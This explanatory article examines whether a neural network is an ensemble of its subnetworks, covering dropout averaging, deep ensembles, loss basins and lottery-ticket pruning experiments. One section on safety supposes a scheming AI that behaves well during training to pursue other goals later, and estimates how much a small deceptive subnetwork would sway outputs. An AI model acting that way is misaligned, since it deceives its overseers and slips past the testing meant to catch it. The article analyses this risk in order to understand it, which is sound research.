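# Dropout, deep ensembles and lottery tickets: is one neural network an average of many models?

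## What it would mean for one network to be many models

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets. Switching off some of its parts leaves a smaller neural network that can still take the same inputs and give the same kind of output. Even a modest network contains more of these smaller networks than anyone could list. Since 2012, researchers have often described the whole network as an ensemble, or committee, of these smaller ones.

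*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout, a training method that switches off a random part of the network at each step. Deep ensembles are groups of networks that start from different random weights and train separately. Frankle and Carbin proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) that an untrained network contains a small part that could learn the task by itself.

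### Units, weights and masks

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice of function returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result goes on to the next layer. In a network that sorts images of handwritten digits, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last produces ten scores, called logits, one per digit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

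The weights begin as random numbers. Training runs the network on a few examples and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gave the right answer a low probability. Gradient descent uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step that way. Ordinary training repeats this thousands of times or more, with another few examples each time, and does not single out any subnetworks.

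A mask is a list of zeros and ones marking which units of a network to keep and which to switch off, and a subnetwork is what remains under a given mask. Three units allow eight masks, and each further unit doubles the number, so a network with n units has 2^n subnetworks, as Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues state in *Dropout* (2014). Twenty units give 1,048,576 subnetworks, and 300 units give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A mask can also act on single weights instead of units, as Frankle and Carbin's do. One of their small test networks has 266,000 weights and therefore 2^266,000 possible masks.

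These subnetworks share weights, so they are not separate models. The weight between two hidden units has the same value in every subnetwork that keeps both units, which is a quarter of all subnetworks. A training step that changes this weight to improve one subnetwork also changes it in every other subnetwork that contains it. So 2^n is the number of possible subnetworks, not the number of independent models, and the whole collection has no more parameters than the original network.

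### Two ways to combine predictions

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models into one. In bagging, the classic method, each model trains on a different random resampling of the data, and the ensemble averages their predictions. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) note in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* that such an average tends to do better on new data than its members do. The gain depends on the models making errors on different inputs, so that they can correct one another. Five copies of one model are therefore no better than one. The members of a deep ensemble differ because they start from different random weights. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give five members as the common size.

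There are two standard ways to do the combining. Both give each model a weight, with the weights summing to one. (These weights express how much a model counts, and have nothing to do with the weights on a network's connections.) The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, multiplies each model's probability for an outcome by the model's weight and adds the results:

P(o) = w₁·P₁(o) + w₂·P₂(o) + …

The normalized geometric mean, or logarithmic pool, raises each probability to the power of the model's weight, multiplies the results, and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one:

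P(o) = P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂ × … / Z

The arithmetic and geometric means can differ a lot. Suppose, as in an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), that one model gives two outcomes the probabilities 0.001 and 0.999, another gives each 0.5, and both models count equally. The arithmetic mean is about 0.25 and 0.75. The geometric mean is about 0.03 and 0.97, so the confident model has most of the influence. If any member gives an outcome zero probability, the geometric mean does too, as Lee, Kondor and Ngo point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The arithmetic mean still gives that outcome some probability if another member does. Drawing an answer from the arithmetic mean is the same as picking one member at random, in proportion to its weight, and drawing the answer from that member.

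Geometric means come naturally to neural networks because the logarithmic pool is an ordinary average of log-odds, which in machine learning means logits, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. Averaging the logits of several networks and applying softmax gives the normalized geometric mean of their predictions. Lee and colleagues conclude more generally that whenever a network ends in softmax and its logits break up into a sum, its output is a logarithmic pool of the pieces. Nearly every classifier and language model meets this condition trivially. The last layer always adds up contributions from its units, so anyone can call each contribution a model and the network their pool. The algebra is correct, but it gives no reason to think that the pieces could do the task alone, or that they would do different things if they could.

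### Letting the data set the weights

Bayesian statistics weights each model by its probability. This weight starts as the prior, the model's probability before the data, and becomes the posterior, its probability given the data. *Bayesian Ensembling* (Waxman, Llorente and Djurić, 2025) describes the update for one observation at a time. Each model's weight is multiplied by the probability the model gave to that observation, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to one.

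Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time, and someone is 90% sure that it is fair. The coin then lands heads on three tosses out of three. The probability of this is 0.5³ = 0.125 if the coin is fair and 0.8³ = 0.512 if it is biased. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 and 0.1 × 0.512 = 0.0512, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives posteriors of 0.69 and 0.31. To predict the next toss, Bayesian model averaging takes the arithmetic mean of the two predictions, weighted by the posteriors.

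| Data so far | Weight of "fair" | Weight of "biased" | Averaged probability of heads next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 3 heads | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 10 heads | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

With still more data, the average nearly always collapses onto a single hypothesis, as *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) stresses. It then in effect selects one hypothesis instead of combining several.

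One exception matters for any question about hidden goals. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, that the coin lands heads 80% of the time until the end of the year and always lands tails after that. Before New Year, this hypothesis gives every toss exactly the same probability as the plain biased one. Each update therefore multiplies both weights by the same number, and their ratio stays at its prior value however many tosses there are.

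For a neural network, each possible setting of all the weights is a hypothesis, and Bayesian model averaging would have to combine the predictions of every setting. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this is intractable for all but the simplest networks. Srivastava and colleagues treated it as the ideal and offered dropout as a way to approach its performance with less computation by approximating an average of subnetworks. This average differs from the Bayesian one because it weights all subnetworks equally, however well they fit the data, and because it is a geometric rather than an arithmetic mean.

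### Basins and unfamiliar data

Researchers often picture the possible weight settings as a landscape in which height is the loss. A basin is a connected region of low loss, but its extent depends on which paths count as connections. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), researchers built curved paths between trained networks along which the training loss stayed essentially as low as at the ends. If any path counts, the good solutions may all lie in one basin, and the term would not distinguish between them. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) therefore counts only straight paths, as do most later discussions.

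The usual test of whether two trained networks, A and B, with about the same loss sit in the same basin is to mix their weights in every proportion from all A to all B. *BUMP* (2026) defines the loss barrier as the highest loss among these mixtures minus the average loss of A and B. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst mixture has a loss of 2.0, the barrier is 1.9 and they sit in different basins. If the barrier is near zero, they share a basin. Two networks separated by a high barrier can still make a good ensemble, because an ensemble averages predictions rather than weights. They can also compute the same function, because reordering the units within a layer, together with their connections, moves a network elsewhere in the loss landscape without changing its function. *BUMP* cites a demonstration that reordering one network's units to match the other's can remove the barrier.

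Substantive differences between two networks show up in how they handle new inputs, but some inputs may not reveal them. Developers usually test a network on examples held back from the same source as the training data, so a digit classifier trained on scanned handwriting is tested on more scanned handwriting. Two such classifiers may agree on almost every held-back scan and still disagree about photographs of house numbers, because nothing in training determined how they should handle photographs. High accuracy on familiar data therefore cannot show whether a network contains one way of solving the task or several that give the same answers on that data.

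### Three claims that are easy to run together

"One network is many models" can mean at least three things.

The averaging claim is that the network's output equals, or nearly equals, a weighted mean of its sub-models' outputs. A sub-model is any smaller model that someone takes the network to contain, whether or not a mask can isolate it. *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (2025) states that a network trained with dropout approximates the mean of the subnetworks sampled during training. Testing the averaging claim requires comparing the network's output directly with the computed mean, on inputs where the sub-models disagree. If all the sub-models gave the same answer, the network would trivially match their mean, and there would effectively be only one model.

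According to the selection claim, training strengthens one sub-model that existed at the start and suppresses the rest. Because this claim is about the network's history, testing it would require identifying the sub-model in the starting weights and following it as the full network trains, to see whether it becomes the solution while the others weaken.

The extraction claim, that a mask can carve a given behavior out of the network, is far weaker. One such mask, with a test of what remains, is enough to establish it. The claim can hold even for an untrained network. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers searched for a good mask in a Wide ResNet-50, a large image-recognition network, with random weights. They found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network, on the ImageNet collection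 of photographs. The random network as a whole could not recognize anything, and the skill came from the search for the mask, which is itself a kind of training. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) records a more general result. Theorists have proved that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork about as accurate as any given target network with bounded weights. Because such subnetworks exist so generally, finding a mask cannot reveal much about the particular network it came from.

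Even so, authors regularly offer evidence for one of these claims as support for another. Frankle and Carbin kept the claims separate. They tested whether trainable subnetworks exist, and labelled the further idea that gradient descent seeks out and trains well-initialized weights an "untested conjecture". Their masks come from networks that have finished training, so finding one does not show what training did with that subnetwork. Later writers have often dropped the distinction. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) says that such subnetworks exist and, within a few sentences, describes the full network as a search space in which training algorithms "identify these subnetworks". *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) is more guarded, but it also says the finding suggests that training resembles identifying a subnetwork that was already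 there. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, collected more than 30 passages that use the lottery metaphor to explain why large networks train well, and they suspect that the words "lottery" and "winning" helped the conjecture become accepted as fact.

Likewise, the number 2^n alone doesn't support the averaging claim, because every network with n units has 2^n subnetworks, even if it was trained without dropout or never trained.

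### Why the question bears on safety

An AI system is scheming if it behaves as its developers want during training and testing because doing so helps it pursue different goals later. If a trained network were a weighted mixture of hypotheses about how to behave, a scheming hypothesis would be like the coin that changes at New Year. It would match a well-behaved hypothesis on all the training data, so the data could not reduce its weight relative to the well-behaved one. Lee and colleagues, who model a network as a pool of subagents with different preferences, warn that large models may have harmful tendencies that conventional testing fails to detect.

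How much a sub-model with a small weight would matter depends on whether the mean is arithmetic or geometric. Suppose a deceptive sub-model has 1% of the weight and gives some harmful action a probability of 0.9, while everything else in the network gives it one in a million. Under the arithmetic mean, the network takes the action about nine times in a thousand. Under the geometric mean, it does so roughly 1.2 times in a million, because a geometric mean stays low when most of the weight is on a very low probability. Finding a mask that extracts a deceptive subnetwork from the same network would not establish either figure, since extraction does not show that the subnetwork has any weight in the output.

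## The view that a dropout-trained network averages its subnetworks

The averaging claim is most plausible for networks trained with dropout, because dropout trains subnetworks one after another and then rescales the weights so that the whole network approximates their mean. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* presented averaging as one of two ways to understand the method. The other is that any of a unit's neighbors may be missing at any step, so training favors units that are useful whichever others are present.

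Srivastava and colleagues describe training with dropout as fitting a collection of 2^n subnetworks, each of which "gets trained very rarely, if at all". But they say dropout probably reduces errors on new data mainly because it breaks up the dependence between units.

### The procedure

For each training example, dropout draws a random mask, which gives each hidden unit a value of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's output by its mask value before passing it on, so units with a 0 contribute nothing. Gradient descent then computes how to change the weights to lower the loss of the remaining subnetwork. Weights attached to a switched-off unit get a gradient of zero from that example. Each update averages the gradients over a small batch of examples, each with its own mask. Srivastava and colleagues found that p = 0.5 works well for hidden units and about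 0.8 for inputs.

At test time every unit stays on. With p = 0.5, about twice as many units are active as during training, so the sums arriving at the next layer would be about twice as large. Multiplying each unit's outgoing weights by p corrects this and is called weight scaling. Below, "the scaled network" means the full network after this correction. Common software instead divides the outputs of the kept units by p during training. Mianjy and Arora (2020) point out in *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training* that the two methods are equivalent.

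Training reaches only a tiny part of the supposed ensemble. In the 2012 experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the networks went through the data 3,000 times. With one mask each time an image is presented, that allows at most 180 million masks. The smallest of these networks had 1,600 hidden units and therefore more than 10^481 subnetworks. Almost none of them are trained directly, and the rest get their weights from the training of other subnetworks.

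The subnetworks count equally in the average only if p = 0.5. Otherwise each counts in proportion to the chance of drawing its mask.

### Where the average is exact

Softmax regression is a network with no hidden layers. It computes one weighted sum of the inputs per class and applies softmax. Write xᵢ for the inputs, wᵢᵧ for the weight from input i to class y, bᵧ for the class's constant, and mᵢ for the mask, which here acts on the inputs. The subnetwork with mask m gives class y the probability

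P_m(y) = exp(bᵧ + Σᵢ mᵢ·wᵢᵧ·xᵢ) / Z_m

where Z_m is the sum of the numerators over all classes. To get the geometric mean, raise each subnetwork's probability to the power q(m), the chance of drawing that mask, and multiply the results. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the numerator becomes the exponential of the average logit. The average of mᵢ over all masks is p, which gives

exp(bᵧ + p·Σᵢ wᵢᵧ·xᵢ) / (a product of the Z_m terms)

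The denominator is the same for every class, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels it. This leaves softmax applied to bᵧ + p·Σᵢ wᵢᵧ·xᵢ, which is exactly the scaled network's output.

The proof requires little beyond logits that depend linearly on the mask. Baldi and Sadowski (2014), in *The dropout learning algorithm*, show that for logistic outputs the result holds for any keep probabilities, even if they differ between units. The result also holds for a network with one hidden layer if dropout acts only on the hidden units. The mask then doesn't affect what the hidden units compute, so they serve as the inputs in the proof.

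With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), of a single logit z. Suppose two units add 2 and −1 to the logit, and dropout keeps each unit with probability 0.5.

| Units kept | Logit | Probability of the first class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| First only | 2 | 0.88 |
| Second only | −1 | 0.27 |
| Both | 1 | 0.73 |

The average logit of the four subnetworks is 0.5. In the scaled network, the units add 1 and −0.5, so the logit is also 0.5 and the output probability is sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62. This is exactly the normalized geometric mean of the four subnetworks' probabilities, but only approximately their arithmetic mean, which is 0.60.

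Unless the subnetworks agree completely, the rescaled geometric mean gives the correct class a higher log-probability than the subnetworks do on average. Before rescaling, the geometric means for the two classes are 0.54 and 0.33, which sum to 0.87. This sum is always below one when the subnetworks disagree, so dividing by it raises the probability of each class. Here it raises the first class from 0.54 to 0.62. The combined prediction can still be worse than the best subnetwork's. If the first class is correct, the subnetwork that keeps only the first unit gives it a probability of 0.88.

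The algebra holds however the weights were obtained, and Baldi and Sadowski note that one can ask what a rule like halving the weights computes at any stage of training. But nobody scales the weights of a network trained without dropout before using it. With unscaled weights, the network in the example has a logit of 1 and gives a probability of 0.73, which is the prediction of the one subnetwork that keeps everything. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that an ordinary network outputs the mean of its subnetworks.

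### Where it becomes an approximation

In a deeper network, a mask on one layer changes the inputs to the next layer's nonlinear functions. Suppose the four sums in the table, 0, 2, −1 and 1, are the inputs to a rectified unit, which turns negative sums into zero. The scaled network feeds this unit the mean input, 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.5. The outputs under the four masks are 0, 2, 0 and 1, and their mean is 0.75. The scaled network's output is a third below this mean because it averages the sums before rectifying them, so the negative sum cancels part of the positive ones.

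Adding a constant of 1 to the unit's input removes the error. The sums become 1, 3, 0 and 2, the rectifier changes none of them, and both calculations give 1.5. In *Maxout Networks*, Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013) state more generally that averaging stays exact in a deep network if each layer is linear over the range of inputs that the different masks produce. They argue that dropout pushes networks toward this condition because every subnetwork has to predict well, so each unit should learn to give about the same output whichever of its inputs are missing. For networks of sigmoid units, which are curved everywhere, Baldi and Sadowski derive bounds on the error and find that errors in different places tend to cancel rather than accumulate.

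Warde-Farley and colleagues measured how the error affects accuracy in networks small enough to check every mask. The networks had two hidden layers of ten rectified units, and so 2^20, or about a million, subnetworks. The researchers trained 50 networks with different training settings on each of seven two-way classification tasks: four pairs of handwritten digits, two pairs of forest types, and an artificial task of telling whether a point lies inside a diamond. For every test input they computed the exact geometric mean of all the subnetworks' predictions, then compared its error rate with the scaled network's. They found no statistically significant difference on any task. The arithmetic mean's error rates were always within 0.75 percentage points of the geometric mean's.

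This is good evidence that the scaled network can replace the average for classifying data like the training data, but weaker evidence that the two compute the same thing. Error rates don't distinguish a predictor that gives the right class a probability of 0.6 from one that gives it 0.95. The test inputs also came from the same sources as the training data, where the subnetworks should agree most because they were trained on similar examples.

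Goodfellow and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities themselves. They used their best maxout network for MNIST and a second network with hyperbolic tangent units. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so it is made of linear pieces, while the hyperbolic tangent is a smooth S-shaped curve. They sampled subnetworks from each network and computed the geometric mean of the subnetworks' predictions. The gap between this mean and the scaled network's prediction shrank as they added samples, and it was smaller for maxout, as expected from the argument about linearity.

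Sampling subnetworks also tests how accurate the scaling approximation is. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 sampled subnetworks per test image to match the scaled network's error rate. Larger samples did slightly better, but the difference was well within the noise. Scaling may lose more accuracy elsewhere. *Dropout Distillation* cites experiments in which averaging sampled subnetworks gave better results than scaling.

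### What the 2025 theory adds

*A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* appears to offer much more general results, and its abstract says that experiments validate every theoretical claim. Its masks act on single weights instead of units. It first proves that in a linear network the average over masks equals the network with its weights multiplied by p, and acknowledges that this result is not new. Its theorem about the mean of the sampled subnetworks is derived for a linear function, where the average is already known exactly, and the derivation omits the factor p. The theorem therefore conflicts with the earlier result unless p is close to 1.

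The experiment for this theorem used networks without nonlinear functions and with p = 0.8. On MNIST, a convolutional network (a type designed for images) and the average of 1,000 of its subnetworks picked the same digit 99.76% of the time. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, was 2.55. The paper calls such values low, though the divergence of a completely certain prediction from a uniform guess among ten digits is only 2.30. A missing scale factor would produce this pattern, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing which class comes first.

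According to the remaining theorems, subnetworks that generalize well are numerous, lie close together, and increase in number exponentially with the size of the network. The key derivations assume that most of the subnetworks sampled in training already generalize. "Generalize" here also means only that a subnetwork's loss on test data is close to its loss on training data, so a subnetwork that does equally badly on both qualifies. For ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, the sampled subnetworks had an average test loss of 3.11 on a ten-class task, which is worse than the 2.30 that results from assigning equal probability to every class. The paper does not prove the averaging claim for nonlinear networks, the only ones for which it was in doubt.

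### Does averaging explain why dropout helps?

Dropout clearly improved the networks of its time. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, it cut the error rate of an ImageNet classifier from 48.6% to 42.4%. But even if the scaled network approximates the average of its subnetworks very well, most of this gain could come from something other than averaging.

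If dropout's gain came from combining many different models, giving the subnetworks their own weights should help, or at least do no harm. Warde-Farley and colleagues tested this on all ten MNIST digits by training 360 networks, each with its own weights, a fixed random mask and its own random resampling of the training data. The ensemble misclassified 1.66% of the test images, while a single network trained with dropout misclassified 1.06%. The comparison is not entirely fair, since 360 is tiny next to the 2^n possible subnetworks and the training settings had been chosen for dropout. Still, it suggests that much of dropout's gain comes from sharing weights.

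A little algebra shows what dropout asks of subnetworks that share weights. Dropout minimizes their average loss, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. For any set of models, this average splits exactly into two parts:

average loss of the models = loss of their normalized geometric mean + disagreement

Disagreement here is the negative logarithm of the sum that came to 0.87 in the two-unit example. If the first class is correct, the subnetworks' average loss is 0.61, which is the loss of their combined prediction (0.47) plus the disagreement (0.14). Disagreement is zero when all the models give the same prediction, and it does not depend on which answer is right. Dropout thus trains the subnetworks both to be accurate as a group and to agree with one another. Training them to agree works against the benefit that ordinary ensembles get from members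 that make different mistakes.

The rival reading focuses on this disagreement term. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) studied generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, with dropout applied to the inputs. In these models the geometric mean is the ordinary model with all inputs present, so dropout is the same as ordinary training plus a penalty. Adding such a penalty to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data is called regularization, and this reading can explain dropout without mentioning an ensemble.

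The most common penalty, L2 or weight decay, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For logistic regression, Wager and colleagues show that dropout's penalty is approximately

½ · (1 − p)/p · Σ P(1 − P)·x²·w²

where the sum runs over all examples and input features, P is the predicted probability for the example, x is the feature's value and w is its weight in the scaled model. For the two-unit example this formula gives 0.147, and the exact value is 0.138.

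Unlike L2, this formula adds no penalty for a weight on examples where its feature is absent (x = 0), and little where the model is already confident (P near 0 or 1). Dropout therefore allows large weights on rare but informative features, such as a word that seldom appears but identifies a document's topic. Wager and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples with some useful feature active, logistic regression reached 73% accuracy with dropout and 66% with L2.

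The disagreement term also changes how to interpret another experiment by Warde-Farley and colleagues. They devised "dropout boosting", which draws the same random masks as dropout but trains each sampled subnetwork to improve the whole ensemble's prediction instead of its own. By the split above, this is dropout's objective without the disagreement penalty. Across 50 matched networks, dropout boosting did no better on average than ordinary gradient descent, while dropout consistently did better. They concluded that noise alone does not produce the benefit and that dropout is an effective ensemble method. The result fits the regularization reading at least as well, because dropout boosting still aims at a good average of the subnetworks but, without the penalty, lacks dropout's gain. However, their updates only approximated the ensemble's true gradient.

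In deep networks the penalty has no such simple form and is not equivalent to weight decay. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) proves that some rescalings of the weights affect weight decay but not dropout. For example, doubling a rectified unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the sum of the squared weights but not the output of any subnetwork. The two methods also perform differently in practice. Srivastava and colleagues report that one network misclassified 1.62% of MNIST test images with L2 weight decay alone and 1.25% with dropout added.

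Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, extended the regularization interpretation to deep language models. They changed dropout so that each update averaged the loss over several masks. This trains more subnetworks per step toward the same objective, and nothing in the averaging view suggests that it should hurt. Yet predictions on held-out text got markedly worse as the number of masks grew. Performance recovered when they added artificial noise to the updates to replace the randomness that averaging had removed. Some of dropout's benefit therefore comes from the randomness of its updates.

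They then replaced dropout entirely with a penalty on how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the hidden layers, along with a simplified form of the noise. This matched dropout's performance in both LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences, and Transformers, the design behind today's large language models. So a network can get dropout's benefit without training any masked subnetworks. The substitute may still make the subnetworks agree, since it comes from an approximation to dropout's objective, but their agreement would then be a side effect of making the network less sensitive to small changes.

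### Subnetworks that training never sampled

The averaging view is right only if the untrained subnetworks, which are the majority, perform well. Mianjy and Arora trained a convolutional network on MNIST with dropout on its last hidden layer only, keeping each unit with probability 0.2. They tested 100 random subnetworks, each with about a fifth of that layer's units, using masks drawn independently of those used in training. As they widened the layer from 100 units to 100,000, the accuracy of these subnetworks approached that of the full network.

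The theorems cover a simpler case, a network with one hidden layer of rectified units that is so wide that its weights barely move from their starting values. The data must also be cleanly separable by such a network. Under these conditions, both the full network and the subnetworks sampled during training reach low error on new data. The theorems do not extend to deep networks whose weights move far during training.

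The experiment gives the averaging view some support but also makes it less interesting. If all the units in a layer contributed equally to a logit, the sum over a random fifth of them would typically vary from mask to mask by about 20% in a layer of 100 units, but by only about 0.6% in a layer of 100,000. The subnetworks of a very wide layer may therefore be competent because they are near-copies of one another. The scaled network would then match their mean, but so would almost any single subnetwork once its output was rescaled.

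### Which networks the view covers

The averaging view applies directly only to networks trained with dropout, and its significance depends on p, the probability of keeping each unit. At p = 0.5, the average is over subnetworks with about half the units. When p is close to 1, almost every sampled subnetwork is nearly the whole network, so calling the result an ensemble means little.

Dropout's usefulness has also varied with the type of network. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019) report in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that dropping single values in convolutional layers has little effect, because neighboring values carry much the same information. They add that some researchers found little or no benefit from dropout in networks that use batch normalization, a technique that standardizes each unit's values across a batch of examples.

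In 2020, Wei and colleagues described dropout as the norm for both small and large language models, but that remark is too old to establish how developers pretrain large language models today. There is some reason to expect dropout to matter less for today's models, since a model that sees most of its training text only once has few chances to memorize it. Srivastava and colleagues found a related effect when they varied the number of MNIST training images from 100 to 50,000. Dropout gave no improvement with the smallest sets, helped more as the data grew, and then helped less once there was enough data to make overfitting less of a problem.

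If a language model was pretrained with a dropout rate of zero, neither the proof nor the experiments on dropout-trained networks support the averaging claim for it.

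## The view that training selects a subnetwork present from the start

The selection claim is that training strengthens one sub-model already present at the start. It could hold for any network, including one trained without dropout. The idea came out of pruning, deleting weights from a trained network to make it smaller. By 2018, engineers could often delete more than 90% of the weights without losing accuracy. But the smaller network usually learned poorly if they gave it new random weights and trained it from scratch. Frankle and Carbin instead tested resetting each remaining weight to the value it had before training.

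### Iterative magnitude pruning

Their procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, has five steps:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the smallest weights, ignoring their signs, by fixing them at zero. A typical round removes 20% of the weights that are left.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 3.

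Seven rounds leave about 21% of the weights, and fifteen leave about 3.5%. The result is a mask and the starting values of the weights it keeps. This subnetwork counts as a winning ticket if, when trained alone, it at least matches the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps. Every round requires a full training run, so Frankle and Carbin kept to small networks and two small image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs in ten classes.

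| Network | Images | Weights in full network | Share kept | Test accuracy compared with full network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenet | MNIST | 266,000 | 13.5% | 0.3 points higher |
| Lenet | MNIST | 266,000 | 3.6% | About equal |
| Conv-2 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | 4.6% | 3.4 points higher |
| Conv-4 | CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | 11.1% | 3.5 points higher |
| Conv-6 | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 26.4% | 3.3 points higher |

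The most important control kept the mask but drew new random weights. On Lenet, the re-randomized networks began to lose accuracy once 21.1% of the weights were left, while the winning tickets did not until 2.9%. With 21% of the weights, a ticket reached its lowest loss on held-out data 2.51 times as fast as the re-randomized network and was half a percentage point more accurate. The result therefore depends on the starting values as well as the mask.

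Frankle and Carbin tested whether the weights in a winning ticket start close to their final values, and found that these weights moved further during training than the other weights did. A winning ticket is a good starting point for learning, but it does not yet contain the solution.

Frankle and Carbin also pruned the three CIFAR-10 networks after training them with dropout. Dropout raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and pruning then raised it by up to another 2.3 to 4.7 points, depending on the network. So a network trained with dropout, a method that averages subnetworks, can also contain a winning ticket, and finding one does not count against the averaging claim.

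### From trainable subnetworks to a theory of training

The evidence above concerns whether trainable subnetworks exist. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that gradient descent finds them. The strongest argument for this conjecture starts from the fact that small networks are hard to train from a random start and large ones are easy, even though most of a large network's weights turn out to be unnecessary. The remaining weights can learn the task alone, but they do much worse from other starting values. A larger network contains more subnetworks, so it is more likely to have at least one with good starting values. If training finds that subnetwork, selection explains why larger networks are easier to train.

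This view would also help explain why large networks do not simply memorize their training data. If the working part of a large network is a small subnetwork, the network is effectively simpler than one would expect from its number of weights. LeNet and its winning tickets both fitted the training images perfectly, but the tickets did slightly better on new images.

However, each mask comes from a fully trained network, so it carries information about the solution that training found. The full network may have reached that solution by adjusting all its weights together, with some ending up near zero. Removing those weights would do little harm, and retraining the rest from the same initial values could lead back to a similar solution. Winning tickets would then exist, and re-randomizing their initial weights would make them perform worse, even if no subnetwork was special before training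 began.

The two accounts differ if the starting weights do not determine the outcome of training. Selection from the start requires the starting weights to favor a particular subnetwork. If small random differences during training determine which solution emerges, the starting weights alone do not determine it.

### Why larger networks needed rewinding

In 2018, the method already worked less well on deeper networks. Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in VGG-19, an image-recognition network with 20 million weights, when they used the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When they instead raised the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps, they found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights.

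Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, traced the problem to the randomness of training. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations. They then mixed the two networks' trained weights in varying proportions to test whether the networks shared a basin. If mixing raised the error by less than 2 percentage points, they called the starting point stable.

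Of the full networks, only LeNet was stable from the start. For the others, error at points between the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. The pruning results also separated LeNet from the other networks. The table gives test accuracy after resetting the surviving weights to their starting values.

| Network | Share kept | Full network | Original starting values | New random values |
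| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet (MNIST) | 3.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 16.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |

For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the original starting values were no better than new ones. On ImageNet, pruned versions of the larger ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 each fell 2.4 points short of the full network and also gained almost nothing from their original starting values. Lower or gradually rising learning rates made the pruned ResNet-20 and VGG-16 match their full networks and also made them stable.

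Frankle and colleagues fixed this by rewinding the surviving weights to an early training step instead of the very start. They had to rewind ResNet-20 to step 500 (0.8% of training), VGG-16 to step 1,000, ResNet-50 to 5.5% of training, and Inception-v3 to 3.5%. At about these points, the pruned networks became stable and began to match the full networks. Frankle and colleagues stopped calling them winning tickets because their starting weights were no longer drawn at random.

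Two runs of ResNet-20 from identical starting weights can end in different basins, so those weights do not determine the solution. This is a serious problem for the view that training selects a subnetwork present from the start. It removes the main reason to think that the starting weights had already determined the subnetwork, though it does not prove that the runs relied on different ones. In addition, a good subnetwork can train alone only after hundreds or thousands of steps of training the full network, which have already changed the subnetwork's weights.

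It could still be true that a short early phase of joint training sets up a subnetwork and the rest of training develops it, which is a weaker version of the claim. The pruned ResNet-50 became stable 5.5% of the way through training, compared with 20% for the full network. But the experiments show only that the subnetwork could finish training alone. They don't show whether it develops independently while the rest of the network is present.

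### How much the mask brings with it

Two further results suggest that much of a ticket's apparent luck comes from the mask. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) repeated the pruning experiments on Lenet and the three small CIFAR-10 networks, changing one ingredient at a time. They found that in these networks, the surviving weights' starting values mattered almost entirely for their signs. Replacing the values did little damage as long as each weight kept its original sign. Setting all the weights to the same size, with their original signs, worked about as well as using the original values.

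Zhou and colleagues also tried freezing the removed weights at their starting values instead of at zero, and the networks usually performed worse. They explain that the mask removes weights that end up small, which have often been moving toward zero during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction. Pruning is therefore partly a form of training, and a "ticket at the start" already differs somewhat from the network that existed at the start.

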